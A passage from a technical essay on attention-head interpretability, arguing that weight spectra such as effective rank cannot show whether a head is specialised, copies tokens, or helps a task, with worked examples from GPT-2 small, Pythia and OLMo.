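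Head 9.6 may illustrate separate functions within one head. Ahmad and colleagues describe two directions in it besides the first-token direction. The seventh strongest separates names from words for actions, with average values of +3.5 and −4.4 respectively. The twenty-eighth strongest picks out names, often more strongly at the first mention than at later ones. In one prompt, "Kevin" scored 5.22 the first time and 2.07 the second. Both directions respond to names, so their functions overlap.

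Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the head runs several independent computations at once. This conclusion fits the response to the first token better than the two responses to names, which could be parts of a single operation. They acknowledge that they describe each direction by when it is active and have not established what it causes. Removing one direction at a time and measuring the effect on several tasks would provide stronger evidence. For now, head 9.6 is a reason not to assume that a head with a well-established role in a circuit has only that role.

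### When a function is spread over several heads

Later layers receive the sum of all the heads' outputs, so even a correct description of every direction in a head could miss what the model computes. Suppose two heads always attend to the same token, and their OV matrices are A + B and −B. Together they act like a single head with the matrix A. If A has rank one and B is strong and diffuse, both heads have diffuse spectra, although their combined output always lies along one direction.

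A head can have a lower effective rank because it shares an operation with other heads, even if the operation itself is no simpler. For example, two heads could each copy tokens along 32 equally strong directions, with no overlap between the two sets. Each head would have an effective rank of 32, but together they would copy along 64 directions.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) shows that training can produce this kind of sharing. It uses transformers trained on sequences that combine several independent hidden processes. To predict the next item, a model has to track each process separately, and it stores them in perpendicular parts of the residual stream. But a head can specialise in one process, combine with others to track one, or contribute to several, depending on the processes, the number of heads and the course of training. Because the correct computation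 is known in advance, this is good evidence that a head which looks uninterpretable on its own can be part of a precise computation. The result does not establish how common this is in language models.

Results on the filter heads suggest that some functions there are spread over many heads. Copying a single filter head's query often had too little effect to change Llama's answer, partly because other heads compensated. Blocking all 79 filter heads from collecting information from the list reduced accuracy on the basic selection task to 22.5%, while blocking 79 random heads gave 99.6%. Similarly, in GPT-2 small, Merullo and colleagues could not select the middle items of a list with one head's direction and had to combine directions from several heads.

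In convolutional image classifiers, groups of components can also be more informative than single ones. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui et al., 2026) measured how much each channel of ResNet-50 contributed to its predictions, then looked for channels that tended to contribute together. These groups corresponded more closely to image classes than individual channels did, even though the method did not use class labels. Channels are not attention heads, so this is at most an analogy.

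For some purposes, a whole head may be too large a unit. In their work on prompt-specific circuits, Franco and colleagues traced indirect object identification in four languages and found that the model used many of the same components in each, but often with different signals. A head that appears in the circuit for every language can therefore use different directions in each. Its weight spectrum is the same for all four, so neither effective rank nor top singular value share can detect this difference.

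## What a diffuse spectrum shows

A high effective rank has at least three possible explanations, which the number alone can't distinguish. The head may combine several functions, it may perform one function that needs many directions, or training may have barely changed its weights. Four unrelated functions that each use 16 equally strong directions give an effective rank of 64, and so does copying 64 unrelated tokens. Random weights give about 59, the baseline from the comparison of circuit and background heads.

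### Telling the explanations apart

A researcher could learn more by checking whether the head's directions line up with token vectors or with the directions that other heads use, and by removing some of the head's directions and measuring the effect on several tasks.

| Explanation | Alignment with tokens or other heads | Effect of removing some directions |
|---|---|---|
| Several functions | Above chance | Different directions matter for different tasks |
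| One broad function | Above chance | The same task suffers, whichever directions are missing |
| Little training | At chance | Little effect on any task |

Comparing the subspaces of different heads can reveal effects of training that don't appear in the spectrum. Yamagiwa and colleagues measure the overlap between two heads' 64-dimensional subspaces with the projection kernel, which is 64 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Random subspaces in GPT-2 small would score about 5.3 (64²/768), rarely varying by more than 0.3. The average across all pairs of heads, comparing queries with queries, keys with keys and so on, was 7.7. Training has therefore shaped the directions of these weights, even though many of their spectra look nearly random. The average doesn't show that every head has learned something, and part of the overlap may come from a few directions that most heads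 share.

Removing directions is the better way to tell whether a head has one function or several, but the test inputs have to cover the whole function. If a head copies names, removing a few of its directions could affect some names more than others, and an analyst who tried only a few names might mistake this for separate functions.

A head that combines functions can also make characteristic errors. Elhage and colleagues point out that if one head in a one-layer model promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The head writes the same vector for "keep" whether the attending word is "in" or "at". These errors are evidence of several functions but not of a diffuse spectrum, since a single direction can promote both "mind" and "bay".

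### Why copying needs many directions

Copying is the clearest case of one function that can need many directions. Suppose a head's OV matrix has rank one, so W_OV = σ u vᵀ. When the head attends to a token with vector x, it adds the following amount to the logit of token j, whose output vector is wⱼ:

σ (v · x)(wⱼ · u)

The token with the largest wⱼ · u gains most if v · x is positive, and the token with the smallest wⱼ · u gains most if it is negative. The head can therefore favour only two tokens, whatever it attends to. It cannot write the vector for "Mary" when it attends to Mary and an unrelated vector for "John" when it attends to John. At best, it can write one vector with opposite signs, which raises "Mary" above "John" in one case and "John" above "Mary" in the other, but leaves it no way to favour "Alice".

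Now suppose a head copies k unrelated tokens, whose vectors t₁ to t_k are perpendicular and have length 1. Copying them equally well without interference means that the head turns each tᵢ into c tᵢ, so that no token raises another's logit. On these tokens, the OV matrix must be

W_OV = c (t₁t₁ᵀ + t₂t₂ᵀ + … + t_k t_kᵀ)

This is already a singular value decomposition, with k equal singular values. If the matrix does nothing else, its effective rank is k and its top singular value share is 1/k. Because only differences between logits affect the prediction, the head can leave out the average of the k vectors and use one fewer direction, so one direction is enough for two tokens.

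A head with 64 directions can't copy all of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens without interference, but it can keep the interference small. Suppose that the token vectors point in random directions and the head passes on r of the 768 dimensions with equal strength. A token's own logit is then a sum of r squares, each about 1/768, so it is about r/768. Another token's logit is a sum of r products with random signs, so its typical size is √r/768. The copied token therefore stands out by a factor of √r:

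| Directions | Own logit divided by typical interference |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2 |
| 16 | 4 |
| 64 | 8 |

Among 50,000 random values, the largest is usually a little over four times the typical size. When copying a token, a head with 64 equal directions would therefore usually rank that token first, while a head with 16 would often fail to. Real token vectors are not random, but the calculation shows why a general copying head might benefit from a diffuse spectrum.

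A carefully arranged matrix can do better than a random one. With only two directions, a head could place 64 tokens around a circle and rank each one first. But each token's neighbours would get 99.5% of its logit, so the head would hardly separate them.

#### When token vectors overlap

Names are not unrelated, because their vectors share whatever marks them as names. Suppose there are 50 names, every pair has the same cosine similarity, and the OV matrix is the sum of the 50 terms xᵢxᵢᵀ. The overlap can concentrate the spectrum dramatically:

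| Cosine between names | Effective rank | Top singular value share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 15.9 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.98 |

All three matrices still raise the attended name's logit more than any other name's. Overlap strengthens the direction that all the names share, which raises every name's logit by the same amount. The other 49 directions determine which name gains most. In the last row, they hold only 2% of the squared strength, but without them the head would raise all the names equally.

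Overlap has this effect only if the head writes more strongly along the shared direction. A head that passes on every name's vector unchanged has 50 equal singular values even when the cosine is 0.5. Its effective rank falls below 50 only if the name vectors span fewer than 50 dimensions.

### The near-rank-one criterion

Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion C2 — Structural Plausibility* takes the opposite view of copying, that a copying head should have an OV matrix near rank one, with a singular value gap of at least 0.8. The criterion tests whether a head's weights look as they should if the head does what a circuit explanation claims.

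The criterion doesn't give a formula for the gap. If it means 1 − σ₂/σ₁, the matrix that copies k unrelated tokens equally well has a gap of zero and fails. A matrix can also pass without being near rank one. If its largest singular value is 1 and the other 63 are 0.2, the gap is exactly 0.8, but the top share is 0.28 and the effective rank is 35.

The criterion best fits a head that copies one shared feature. In models slightly larger than the ones in their paper, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy some mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. A head that copies only plurality can use a single direction, writing a positive amount for plural words and a negative amount for singular ones. The criterion is therefore reasonable for some heads in subject-verb agreement, one of the tasks that Mechanistic Validity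 studies. It could also fit a head that only distinguishes two tokens.

A nearly rank-one OV matrix is a poor fit for name movers, because they have to copy whichever name they attend to. If a name mover did have one, its top direction would most likely carry something all names share.

Mechanistic Validity reports no singular value gap for a copying head. Its evidence for the indirect object circuit comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to pick out features. One direction the autoencoder found has a cosine of 0.82 with the OV matrix of head 8.6, and another has a cosine of 0.72 with head 3.0. Wang and colleagues classed head 8.6 as an S-inhibition head and head 3.0 as a duplicate token head, so neither result tests the claim about copying. The criterion usefully requires a comparison with random heads from the same layer, but the site gives none alongside these cosines.

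### The copying score

Copying depends on whether the head writes the same direction that it reads, and singular values don't record this. The eigenvalue test that Elhage and colleagues used does. They applied it to the OV matrix combined with the model's embedding and output weights, which gives a map from attended tokens to logits. A positive eigenvalue belongs to a combination of tokens that raises its own logits. One can summarise the eigenvalues λᵢ as a copying score:

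copying score = Σ λᵢ / Σ |λᵢ|

The score is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and −1 if they are all negative. A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, and many complex ones, so its score is close to zero. The following examples act directly on perpendicular tokens:

| What the matrix does | Effective rank | Top share | Copying score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises each of 64 tokens | 64 | 0.016 | 1 |
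| Lowers each of 64 tokens | 64 | 0.016 | −1 |
| Turns each of 64 tokens into the next, in a cycle | 64 | 0.016 | 0 |
| Copies one shared feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first three matrices have identical spectra but opposite or unrelated effects. The first and last both copy, but the first has the highest possible effective rank and the last has the lowest. Effective rank therefore can't replace the copying score, and the score doesn't show how many directions a head copies.

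A high copying score is strong evidence of copying but not proof. The matrix with rows (−1, −2) and (3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, so its score is 1, but when the head attends to the first token, it lowers that token's logit by 1 and raises the other's by 3. Elhage and colleagues warn about such cases, which can occur when the eigenvectors are not perpendicular. The eigenvalues and the diagonal entries have the same sum, so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens raise their own logits on average. A more direct test is to check how often each token raises its own logit most, as Wang and colleagues did for the name movers.

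The score can also miss functions that resemble copying. Some heads in Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models help complete words that the tokeniser splits when no space comes before them. At the fragment "R", such a head attends back to " Ralph" and predicts "alph". This is one function, but it needs a different output for each word, so it may need many directions. Because the head attends to one token and predicts another, its eigenvalues need not be positive.

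### A flat QK spectrum can produce sharp attention

Matching identical tokens is the QK counterpart of copying. For 64 perpendicular token vectors, a QK matrix with 64 equal singular values can give a score of c to every pair of identical tokens and 0 to every other pair. Its effective rank is 64, the maximum. If one of 100 available tokens matches, the head gives it this share of its attention:

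eᶜ / (eᶜ + 99)

The right token gets 99.6% of the attention when c = 10 but only 1.1%, barely more than an even split, when c = 0.1. The two matrices have the same effective rank and top singular value share because c cancels out of both measures. A diffuse spectrum therefore does not imply diffuse attention, which depends on how much higher the head scores the right token than the others.

Induction heads need this kind of matching because they compare the current token with the token identities that a previous token head has copied one position along. In a two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues combined the two heads' matrices and found that the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matching and copying. They had first noticed these heads because of their strong connection to the previous token head. A strong connection need not have positive eigenvalues, so finding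 them supports the explanation.

A theoretical result goes further and links even spectra to selective attention. Bao, Hataya and Karakida (2024), in *Self-attention Networks Localize When QK-eigenspectrum Concentrates*, studied a one-layer model whose token vectors follow a random walk. They called attention localised if only a few tokens were likely to influence training through it. Assuming a symmetric QK matrix and random steps that vary equally in every direction, the result depends on the eigenvalues wᵢ through

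ξ = Σ wᵢ / √(Σ wᵢ²)

and on the matrix's overall strength. Attention localises when ξ is far from zero and the matrix is strong enough. The "concentration" in the paper's title means that the eigenvalues are close to one another, which makes the spectrum diffuse in the sense used here.

If all the eigenvalues are positive, they are also the singular values, and ξ² is the participation ratio of the unsquared singular values. A more diffuse spectrum then favours more localised attention. If half of the eigenvalues are negative and as large as the positive ones, ξ is zero and attention stays fairly uniform, although the singular values are the same. This is a clear counterexample to inferring selectivity from effective rank, but the model is too simple to predict what a GPT-2 head will do, since real QK matrices are not symmetric and Bao and colleagues replaced the softmax with a piecewise linear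 approximation.

### The identity head 4.7

Some heads attend mainly to their own position. Yamagiwa and colleagues identified head 4.7 of GPT-2 small as one of these identity heads after noticing that it acts as a hub. It had the highest scores of any head in the model both for reading directions written by earlier heads through its value weights and for writing directions that later heads read through their keys. The projection kernel used to compute these scores counts all 64 directions equally, so the scores don't depend on the strongest direction alone.

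Head 4.7 is a background head for indirect object identification, but it has a recognisable attention pattern and many possible connections to other heads. If it relays a broad range of information, that single function would need many directions. Yamagiwa and colleagues don't report its OV spectrum or test the model without it, so this remains a hypothesis.

It is also unclear what purpose such a relay would serve. The residual stream already carries information forward at each position, as Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge, so a head that copies a token's vector to the same position only strengthens part of it. If the OV matrix had negative eigenvalues, the head would remove part of the vector. The spectrum could be equally flat in both cases, so a sensible next step would be to compute head 4.7's copying score to distinguish them.

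Several early heads are identity heads too, including 0.1, which Wang and colleagues classed as a duplicate token head. The two roles are compatible because a head that matches identical tokens also matches each token with itself, so it should attend mainly to its own position when the text contains no repetition.

### Do previous token heads have concentrated spectra?

Mechanistic Validity uses "copy the previous token" as its example of a single operation with one or two dominant singular values. This operation involves both finding the previous token and copying its identity. The argument above applies to the copying, so the OV matrix may need many directions. Finding the token depends on position, which could take far fewer directions.

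Elhage and colleagues explain how a QK matrix can make a head attend to a token at a fixed distance if the model represents positions as waves of different frequencies. Each wave occupies two dimensions, and moving forward one token rotates the position's coordinates in those dimensions by a fixed angle. The QK matrix can apply this one-token rotation, which makes the attention score highest for the previous token. A rotation scales both dimensions equally, so each wave adds two equal singular values.

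With one wave, the effective rank is 2, as the claim predicts, but the head is a poor previous token head. A wave that repeats every four tokens gives equal scores to the tokens one, five and nine places back, while one that repeats every 1,024 tokens gives neighbouring positions almost the same score. Using waves with periods of 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 together solves both problems. At unit strength, the previous token scores at least 1 above every other position in GPT-2's 1,024-token window, and multiplying the matrix by 12 gives it more than 99% of the attention. This head has ten equal singular values, so its effective rank is 10 and its top share is 0.1. Its spectrum is concentrated compared with a random head's, but it isn't dominated by one or two directions.

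A small trained example seems to support the stronger claim. The blog post *Sparse attention 4* reports this QK matrix for a toy previous token head:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | −0.41 | 1.35 |
| Row 2 | 0.19 | −2.25 |

The toy head's singular values are about 2.65 and 0.25, so its top share is 0.99. But small matrices are often this concentrated by chance. A two-by-two matrix of independent, normally distributed numbers has an average top share of 0.89, and nearly one in five reaches 0.99. The toy head also only had to separate the previous token from three other positions, which one direction can do.

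In models with rotary position embeddings, *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) finds that heads that attend at a fixed distance have almost rank-one queries and keys. The queries barely vary from token to token, and neither do the keys, so the rotation determines most of the variation in the scores. Its medium and high frequencies combine to produce a peak at a particular distance. This finding is about activations, and it doesn't establish that the weights are low-rank. Nearly constant queries and keys leave most of the QK matrix's directions unused on real text, but those directions may still have large singular values.

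The best evidence for GPT-2 small is Franco and Crovella's finding that head 4.11 mainly uses one direction to compute its attention scores, although a head with a broad spectrum can also do this. The claim is therefore plausible for QK matrices and doubtful for OV matrices. Computing both spectra for heads 2.2 and 4.11 would test it.

### How many relations a head can store

A head can store many more relations than it has directions. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, studied how many rules of the form "item A attends to item B" one attention layer can hold. The layer must identify every related pair among whichever items appear together. Its limited resource is the total key dimension D, the number of heads times the head dimension.

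Part of the answer comes from counting. A layer that can store any set of m′ relations among m items must have a different setting of its weights for each possible set. The number of query and key weights is 2 × D × the model's width. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, D must grow at least in proportion to

(m′ / model width) × log(m² / m′)

The number of relations a head can store depends on the model's width as well as on the number of directions. If 6,144 items each attend to one other item, specifying all the relations takes about 77,000 bits. One GPT-2 small head has 98,304 query and key weights, so at one bit per weight, this count does not rule out storing all 6,144 relations in 64 directions.

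Adler's simplest construction shows what the spectrum of such a head could look like. It gives every item its own coordinate and a random code of +1s and −1s. An item's key is its own code, and its query is the code of the item it should attend to. With codes of length 64, the correct item scores 64, while the others typically score about 8 above or below zero. For 6,144 items, the QK matrix would have an effective rank of about 63, slightly above the random baseline for a GPT-2 head. A head with a nearly flat spectrum can therefore store thousands of relations, so effective rank does not measure how many relations a head stores.

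This construction avoids a problem that real models have, because GPT-2 has only 768 dimensions for its token vectors. The vectors overlap, which causes interference that grows with the number of relations a head handles. In experiments with a simplified model that takes the highest score from any head, Adler found that the smallest sufficient budget followed

D ≈ 1.19 × m log m / model width

when each item had one target. The best results usually came from dividing the budget among several small heads, even though no item ever had to attend to two others at once.

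The formula underestimates the budget a full transformer layer needs. With natural logarithms, it gives a budget of about 83 for 6,144 items and a width of 768. Adler trained a layer of this size on GPT-2's token vectors, using a task in which the model had to recall an item's stored partner and then find what that partner was paired with in the prompt. Accuracy approached 100% only when the budget reached about 512 and the layer had several heads. With one head and a budget of 256 or more, some training runs failed completely and the rest levelled off at about 81%. Training difficulty may explain part of the gap, so these results don't establish the most that a single head could store.

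## Why a specialised head need not be right for the task

Even if a head's spectrum proved that the head was specialised, it would not show whether the head matters for a particular task or pushes the model towards the right answer. A head that specialises in closing brackets may have no effect on which name GPT-2 small predicts. Another head may strongly affect that prediction but push the model towards the wrong name.

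### Why a spectrum cannot show the direction of an effect

When a head gives a share a of its attention to a token with vector x, that token's direct contribution to the logit difference is

contribution = a d · (W_OV x)

where d is the output vector of the right name minus that of the wrong one. (This leaves aside the final layer normalisation.) Replacing W_OV with −W_OV reverses the sign of the contribution on every prompt. It does not change where the head attends or, as noted earlier, the singular values, because the minus signs can go into the output directions:

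−W_OV = σ₁ (−u₁) v₁ᵀ + σ₂ (−u₂) v₂ᵀ + …

Any rule that uses only singular values must therefore classify both heads the same way, and if it is used to judge direction, it will be wrong for one of them. A better summary of the singular values than effective rank would not help, because the two heads have identical singular values. Output spectra have the same limitation, since the reversed head's outputs are the negatives of the original's.

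Rotations extend the argument to whether a head matters at all. If P and R are rotations, then

P W_OV Rᵀ = σ₁ (P u₁)(R v₁)ᵀ + σ₂ (P u₂)(R v₂)ᵀ + …

which again has the same singular values. Rotating only the output side can point the vector W_OV x in any direction without changing its length. The contribution can then take any value from −a|d||W_OV x| to a|d||W_OV x|, including zero.

A specialised head's direct effect on the task can be zero on every prompt. If a task uses 100 names, the differences between their output vectors span at most 99 of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. A head writes in at most 64 directions, so we could rotate all of them to be orthogonal to these differences. The rotated head would have no direct effect on the choice between any two of the names, although it could still act through later heads.

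Reversing the sign of the QK matrix gives the lowest score to the token that had the highest, but leaves the matrix's singular values unchanged.

Tests that use the weights in other ways, such as the copying test for the name movers, do reveal the sign.

### Negative and backup name movers

The two negative name movers in GPT-2 small, heads 10.7 and 11.10, closely resemble the reversed head in this argument. Wang and colleagues noticed them because patching their direct paths to the logits raised the logit difference instead of lowering it. When they reversed the sign of these heads' OV matrices and repeated their copying test, the attended name had one of the five highest logits 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. The name movers scored about as high without the reversal. The negative heads are not exact negatives of the name movers, so their spectra may differ, but we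 couldn't tell from that difference which heads raise the right name's score and which lower it.

Both heads belong to the circuit, so the mean effective rank of its 26 heads averages over heads that help the model choose the right name and heads that hinder it. Ranking heads by the absolute size of their causal effect would also mix the two kinds.

A head that lowers the right answer's score on these prompts may still be useful to the model. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative heads make the model's predictions less confident, which reduces the loss when the model is wrong. Suppose only two names are possible and copying a name is correct 90% of the time. A model that gives the copied name a probability of 99% has an average loss of 0.47, while one that gives it 90% has an average loss of 0.33. Reducing overconfidence lowers the average loss, even though it lowers the right name's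 score in most cases.

A head may also be performing copy suppression, which Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* describes as heads suppressing incorrect copying of tokens. Such a head would appear to make a mistake on prompts where the copied name is correct.

The eight backup name movers show that a head's role can change while its weights stay the same. Wang and colleagues found that, before the name movers are ablated, four of the eight behave much like name movers and two attend equally to both names and copy both. Another mainly copies the first mention of the repeated name, and the last seems to copy the subjects of clauses. At least two of the eight therefore tend to copy the wrong name before the ablation. Ablating the name movers doesn't change the backup heads' weight spectra, so the spectra cannot show which role a head is playing.

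Changing the prompt may also change what a head contributes. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentioned the indirect object again, such as "Mary had a good day", the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. GPT-2 small then scored the wrong name higher than the right one on 23% of prompts, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence about the other person did not have this effect. The S-inhibition heads, which normally attend to the repeated subject, also attended to the second "Mary". They may therefore have steered the name movers away from the right answer, although Wang and colleagues say they do not fully understand what happened.

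### How many low-rank heads would belong to the circuit

Even a real difference between circuit heads and background heads can be a poor guide to individual heads, because background heads are much more common. Take an invented example in which half of the 26 circuit heads in GPT-2 small, but only a fifth of the 118 background heads, have an effective rank below some cut-off. The cut-off selects

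26 × 0.5 = 13 circuit heads and 118 × 0.2 ≈ 23.6 background heads

About 36% of the selected heads (13 of 36.6) belong to the circuit, twice the 18% expected from picking heads at random. The measure is therefore informative, but a selected head is still more likely to be outside the circuit than in it. The cut-off also misses the other 13 circuit heads. If it selects negative name movers as often as other circuit heads, then on average one of the 13 circuit heads it selects will lower the correct name's score.

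Smaller circuits make the problem worse. Xu found an induction circuit of four heads in OLMoE 1B-7B, which has 256 heads. With the same invented rates, a cut-off would select two circuit heads and about 50 others, so about 4% of the selected heads would belong to the circuit.

### Xu's results on natural-text models

Xu tested whether heads with varied outputs matter for induction in models trained on ordinary text. As in the small-model experiment, Xu treated a high output rank as the sign of specialisation. Each of the 2,000 prompts contains a token A followed by a token B and ends with A again, and the model has to predict B.

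In a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, Xu removed six heads chosen by their output spectra:

| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 16.1% |
| Six spectrally chosen heads | 0.85% |
| Random heads in the same layers | 10.6% |
| All heads in those layers | 0% |

The chosen heads clearly matter more than the random ones. Removing them lowered performance by 15.3 percentage points, nearly three times the 5.5-point drop from removing the random heads, not about four times as Xu writes. But only three of the six chosen heads are induction heads, and removing any one of these lowered performance by 5 to 10 points. The other three are previous-token heads, and removing any one of them lowered it by at most one point.

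The previous-token heads may still matter, because induction heads depend on information from such heads and several of them may be able to replace one another. In three larger models, removing the eight or nine most selective previous-token heads together reduced induction accuracy to 0.3% or less.

It is also unclear which spectral score Xu used to select the six heads. Xu describes them as the top six by the time-integrated score, but elsewhere ranks head 6.9 fifth by that score, and 6.9 is not among the six. Xu may instead have ranked heads by the difference between their highest and lowest effective rank, which puts 6.9 fourteenth.

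The ranking, whichever score produced it, was much better at finding specialised heads than at finding heads for this task. Of the top 30 heads, 28 had one of the attention patterns that Xu counts as specialised, but only five were induction heads. Most of the others attended to their own position or to the previous token.

The larger Pythia 410M has 384 heads, of which 11 have strong induction attention. Removing all 11 reduced accuracy from 3.7% to zero, but only three of them were among the top 30 heads in the spectral ranking, compared with about one expected by chance. Removing the top six heads in that ranking reduced accuracy to 2.1%. The ranking is therefore somewhat informative, but would miss most of this circuit.

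Head 11.14 attends mainly to the first token, and induction is only its second-strongest pattern, yet removing it alone halved induction accuracy. The specialisation ranking was even less useful in the models with about a billion active parameters, where general-purpose heads in early layers ranked highest.

Random controls can also vary widely. In Pythia 1B, Xu removed random sets of heads matched by layer to a group of 11 induction heads. Removing the first set raised accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%. Removing eight other sets, one at a time, gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28.3%, with a mean of 8.0%. Xu could not explain the increases. Most of the paper's other controls, including the 10.6% above, use only one random set, so their margins are less certain than they appear.

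### Heads with the right attention pattern

Choosing heads by what they attend to does not guarantee that they help with the task either. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested four tasks in three models with about a billion active parameters. For each task, Xu looked for heads with attention patterns that the task seemed to require, replaced their outputs with the average output and recorded the effect. The table shows the change in accuracy on indirect object identification, in percentage points. Brackets give the mean change for ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

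| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five with a name mover pattern | +7 (+2.7) | −17 (−9.6) | −18 (−0.5) |
| Five with an S-inhibition pattern | −33 (−4.4) | −32 (−6.6) | +1 (−10.6) |
| Strong previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |

All three models can do the task, but the same attention pattern is essential in one and unnecessary in another. The name movers that were central in GPT-2 small appear to be dispensable in Pythia 1B. (Xu states that GPT-2 small cannot do this task, which contradicts the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues measured. Xu's figure probably comes from a retrained model of the same size.)

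The clearest case of heads working against a task comes from prompts like "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome. Alice lives in". Pythia 1B gave the right city 49% of the time. Xu selected the five heads that best fitted the expected pattern of attention from the end of the prompt to the right city. Removing all five raised accuracy to 86.4%, while removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 7.6 points. Removing just one of the five raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points, depending on the head.

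These heads attended almost as much to the wrong city as to the right one, and on other texts four of the five attend mainly to the first token. Xu suggests that what they write about the first token competes with the correct answer. The ablations support the claim that these heads interfere, but not this explanation. In OLMo 1B, the five heads selected in the same way were also mainly first-token heads, yet three helped, one interfered and one had almost no effect. Xu acknowledges that Pythia 1B is the only clear case of a whole group interfering.

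Whether a head matters can also depend on how performance is measured. Removing the S-inhibition heads in OLMoE reduced the average logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, but these heads would look irrelevant by accuracy alone, because removing them barely affected how often the right name came first, as the table shows.

### When weight-based and causal methods disagree

Mechanistic Validity does not claim that a low effective rank in a QK matrix shows whether the head's attention patterns are correct for the task or whether the head is necessary. The gap appears in the site's work on subject-verb agreement, where its weight-based classifier and attribution patching identified almost entirely different components. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion C5 — Convergent Validity* offers three explanations: one method may be flawed, the two may detect different real properties, or "the circuit for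 subject-verb agreement" may be too vague to have one answer. The second explanation would fit the argument above, since components can have distinctive weights without affecting the task, or affect the task without having distinctive weights. Attribution patching could also be part of the problem, because it is an approximation and its list may contain errors.

Unrelated methods would produce a similarity near zero. If each picked 20 of 144 heads at random, they would share about three, giving a Jaccard similarity of 0.07. The site's suggested pass mark for circuits of up to 20 components is 0.5, which would require about 13 shared heads. The site does not list the components that either method chose, although its own rules require that list. The classifier also uses more than effective rank, so the result is a reason for caution about weight-based selection in general, not a direct test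 of effective rank.

For yes-or-no decisions about circuit membership, Mechanistic Validity's *F03 — Convergent Validity* recommends Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance matters because most heads are outside any given circuit. Suppose two methods each select 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 13 of their selections overlap. Both methods also exclude the same 105 heads, so they agree on 82% of all heads. But chance alone would produce 70% agreement, so κ is only 0.39, which the site classes as poor. Even a high κ would not prove that the methods had found the right heads, because they could share a bias. It also would not show the direction of each head's effect.

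### Checks that close the gap

A researcher can find out whether a head helps or hinders the task by ablating it and recording the sign of the change in the logit difference, as well as the change in accuracy. Path patching can then separate the head's direct effect on the output from its effects through later heads. Testing heads one at a time and in groups helps detect backup heads and heads whose effects cancel out.

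Control heads should come from the same layers as the chosen heads and include many random sets. If the chosen heads have a larger effect than all n random sets, the p-value is 1/(n + 1). With ten sets, the lowest possible p-value is about 9%, and reaching 5% takes 19 sets. The effect can also be compared with the spread of the controls. For the name movers in OLMoE, the drop of 18 points is more than three standard deviations from the mean of the random sets.

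Same-layer controls are less useful in the first layer, where removing almost any heads can be destructive. In a test on continuing sequences such as days of the week, Xu found that removing five selected first-layer heads from OLMo lowered the score by 81 points, compared with an average of 57.5 for five random ones.

The most convincing evidence that a circuit matters specifically for its own task would be that removing the indirect object circuit damages indirect object identification but not subject-verb agreement, while removing the agreement circuit does the opposite. Mechanistic Validity includes a table for such results, covering three circuits and four tasks, but only one of its 12 cells is filled. That cell reports an 87% drop when the indirect object circuit is removed. This misreads the original result, in which 87% is the share of performance that remains when everything except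 the circuit is removed.

A measure based on the loss would provide evidence of a different kind. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, who are a different group from the one that studied indirect objects, adapt the local learning coefficient, which Mechanistic Validity pairs with effective rank, to single heads. Let V(t) be the volume of weight settings, close to the trained ones, that change the loss by less than t. The coefficient λ is

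λ = −log₂ [V(t/2) / V(t)], as t approaches zero

Halving the permitted change in loss shrinks the volume by a factor of 2^λ. If the loss rises with the square of the distance in k directions and is flat in all others, λ is k/2. "Refined" means that only one head's weights vary, that the loss is measured on a chosen kind of text, or both.

In a two-layer attention-only model, second-layer heads with low coefficients tended to carry out simple algorithms such as induction or bracket matching, while those with high coefficients had memorised many common token sequences. Effective rank may order the heads differently. An induction head can need many directions to match and copy different tokens, so it could have a diffuse spectrum despite a low coefficient. Computing both measures for the same heads would test this.

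Heads that look alike on one kind of text can differ on another. Two induction heads, for example, had nearly identical coefficients on general text, but one had a much higher coefficient on computer code. Removing that head did the most damage to predictions involving punctuation and syntax, which supports the difference. A head's weight spectrum could not show this because it is the same for every text.

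Wang, Hoogland and colleagues trust the order of their coefficient estimates more than the values, and they rely on how the coefficients change during training, which requires saved checkpoints. The coefficient also doesn't show whether a head helps or hurts, because the loss can be equally sensitive to a head that raises the right name's score and one that lowers it. On indirect object prompts, it would probably miss the backup name movers too, because changing their weights should make little difference to the loss while the name movers still work.
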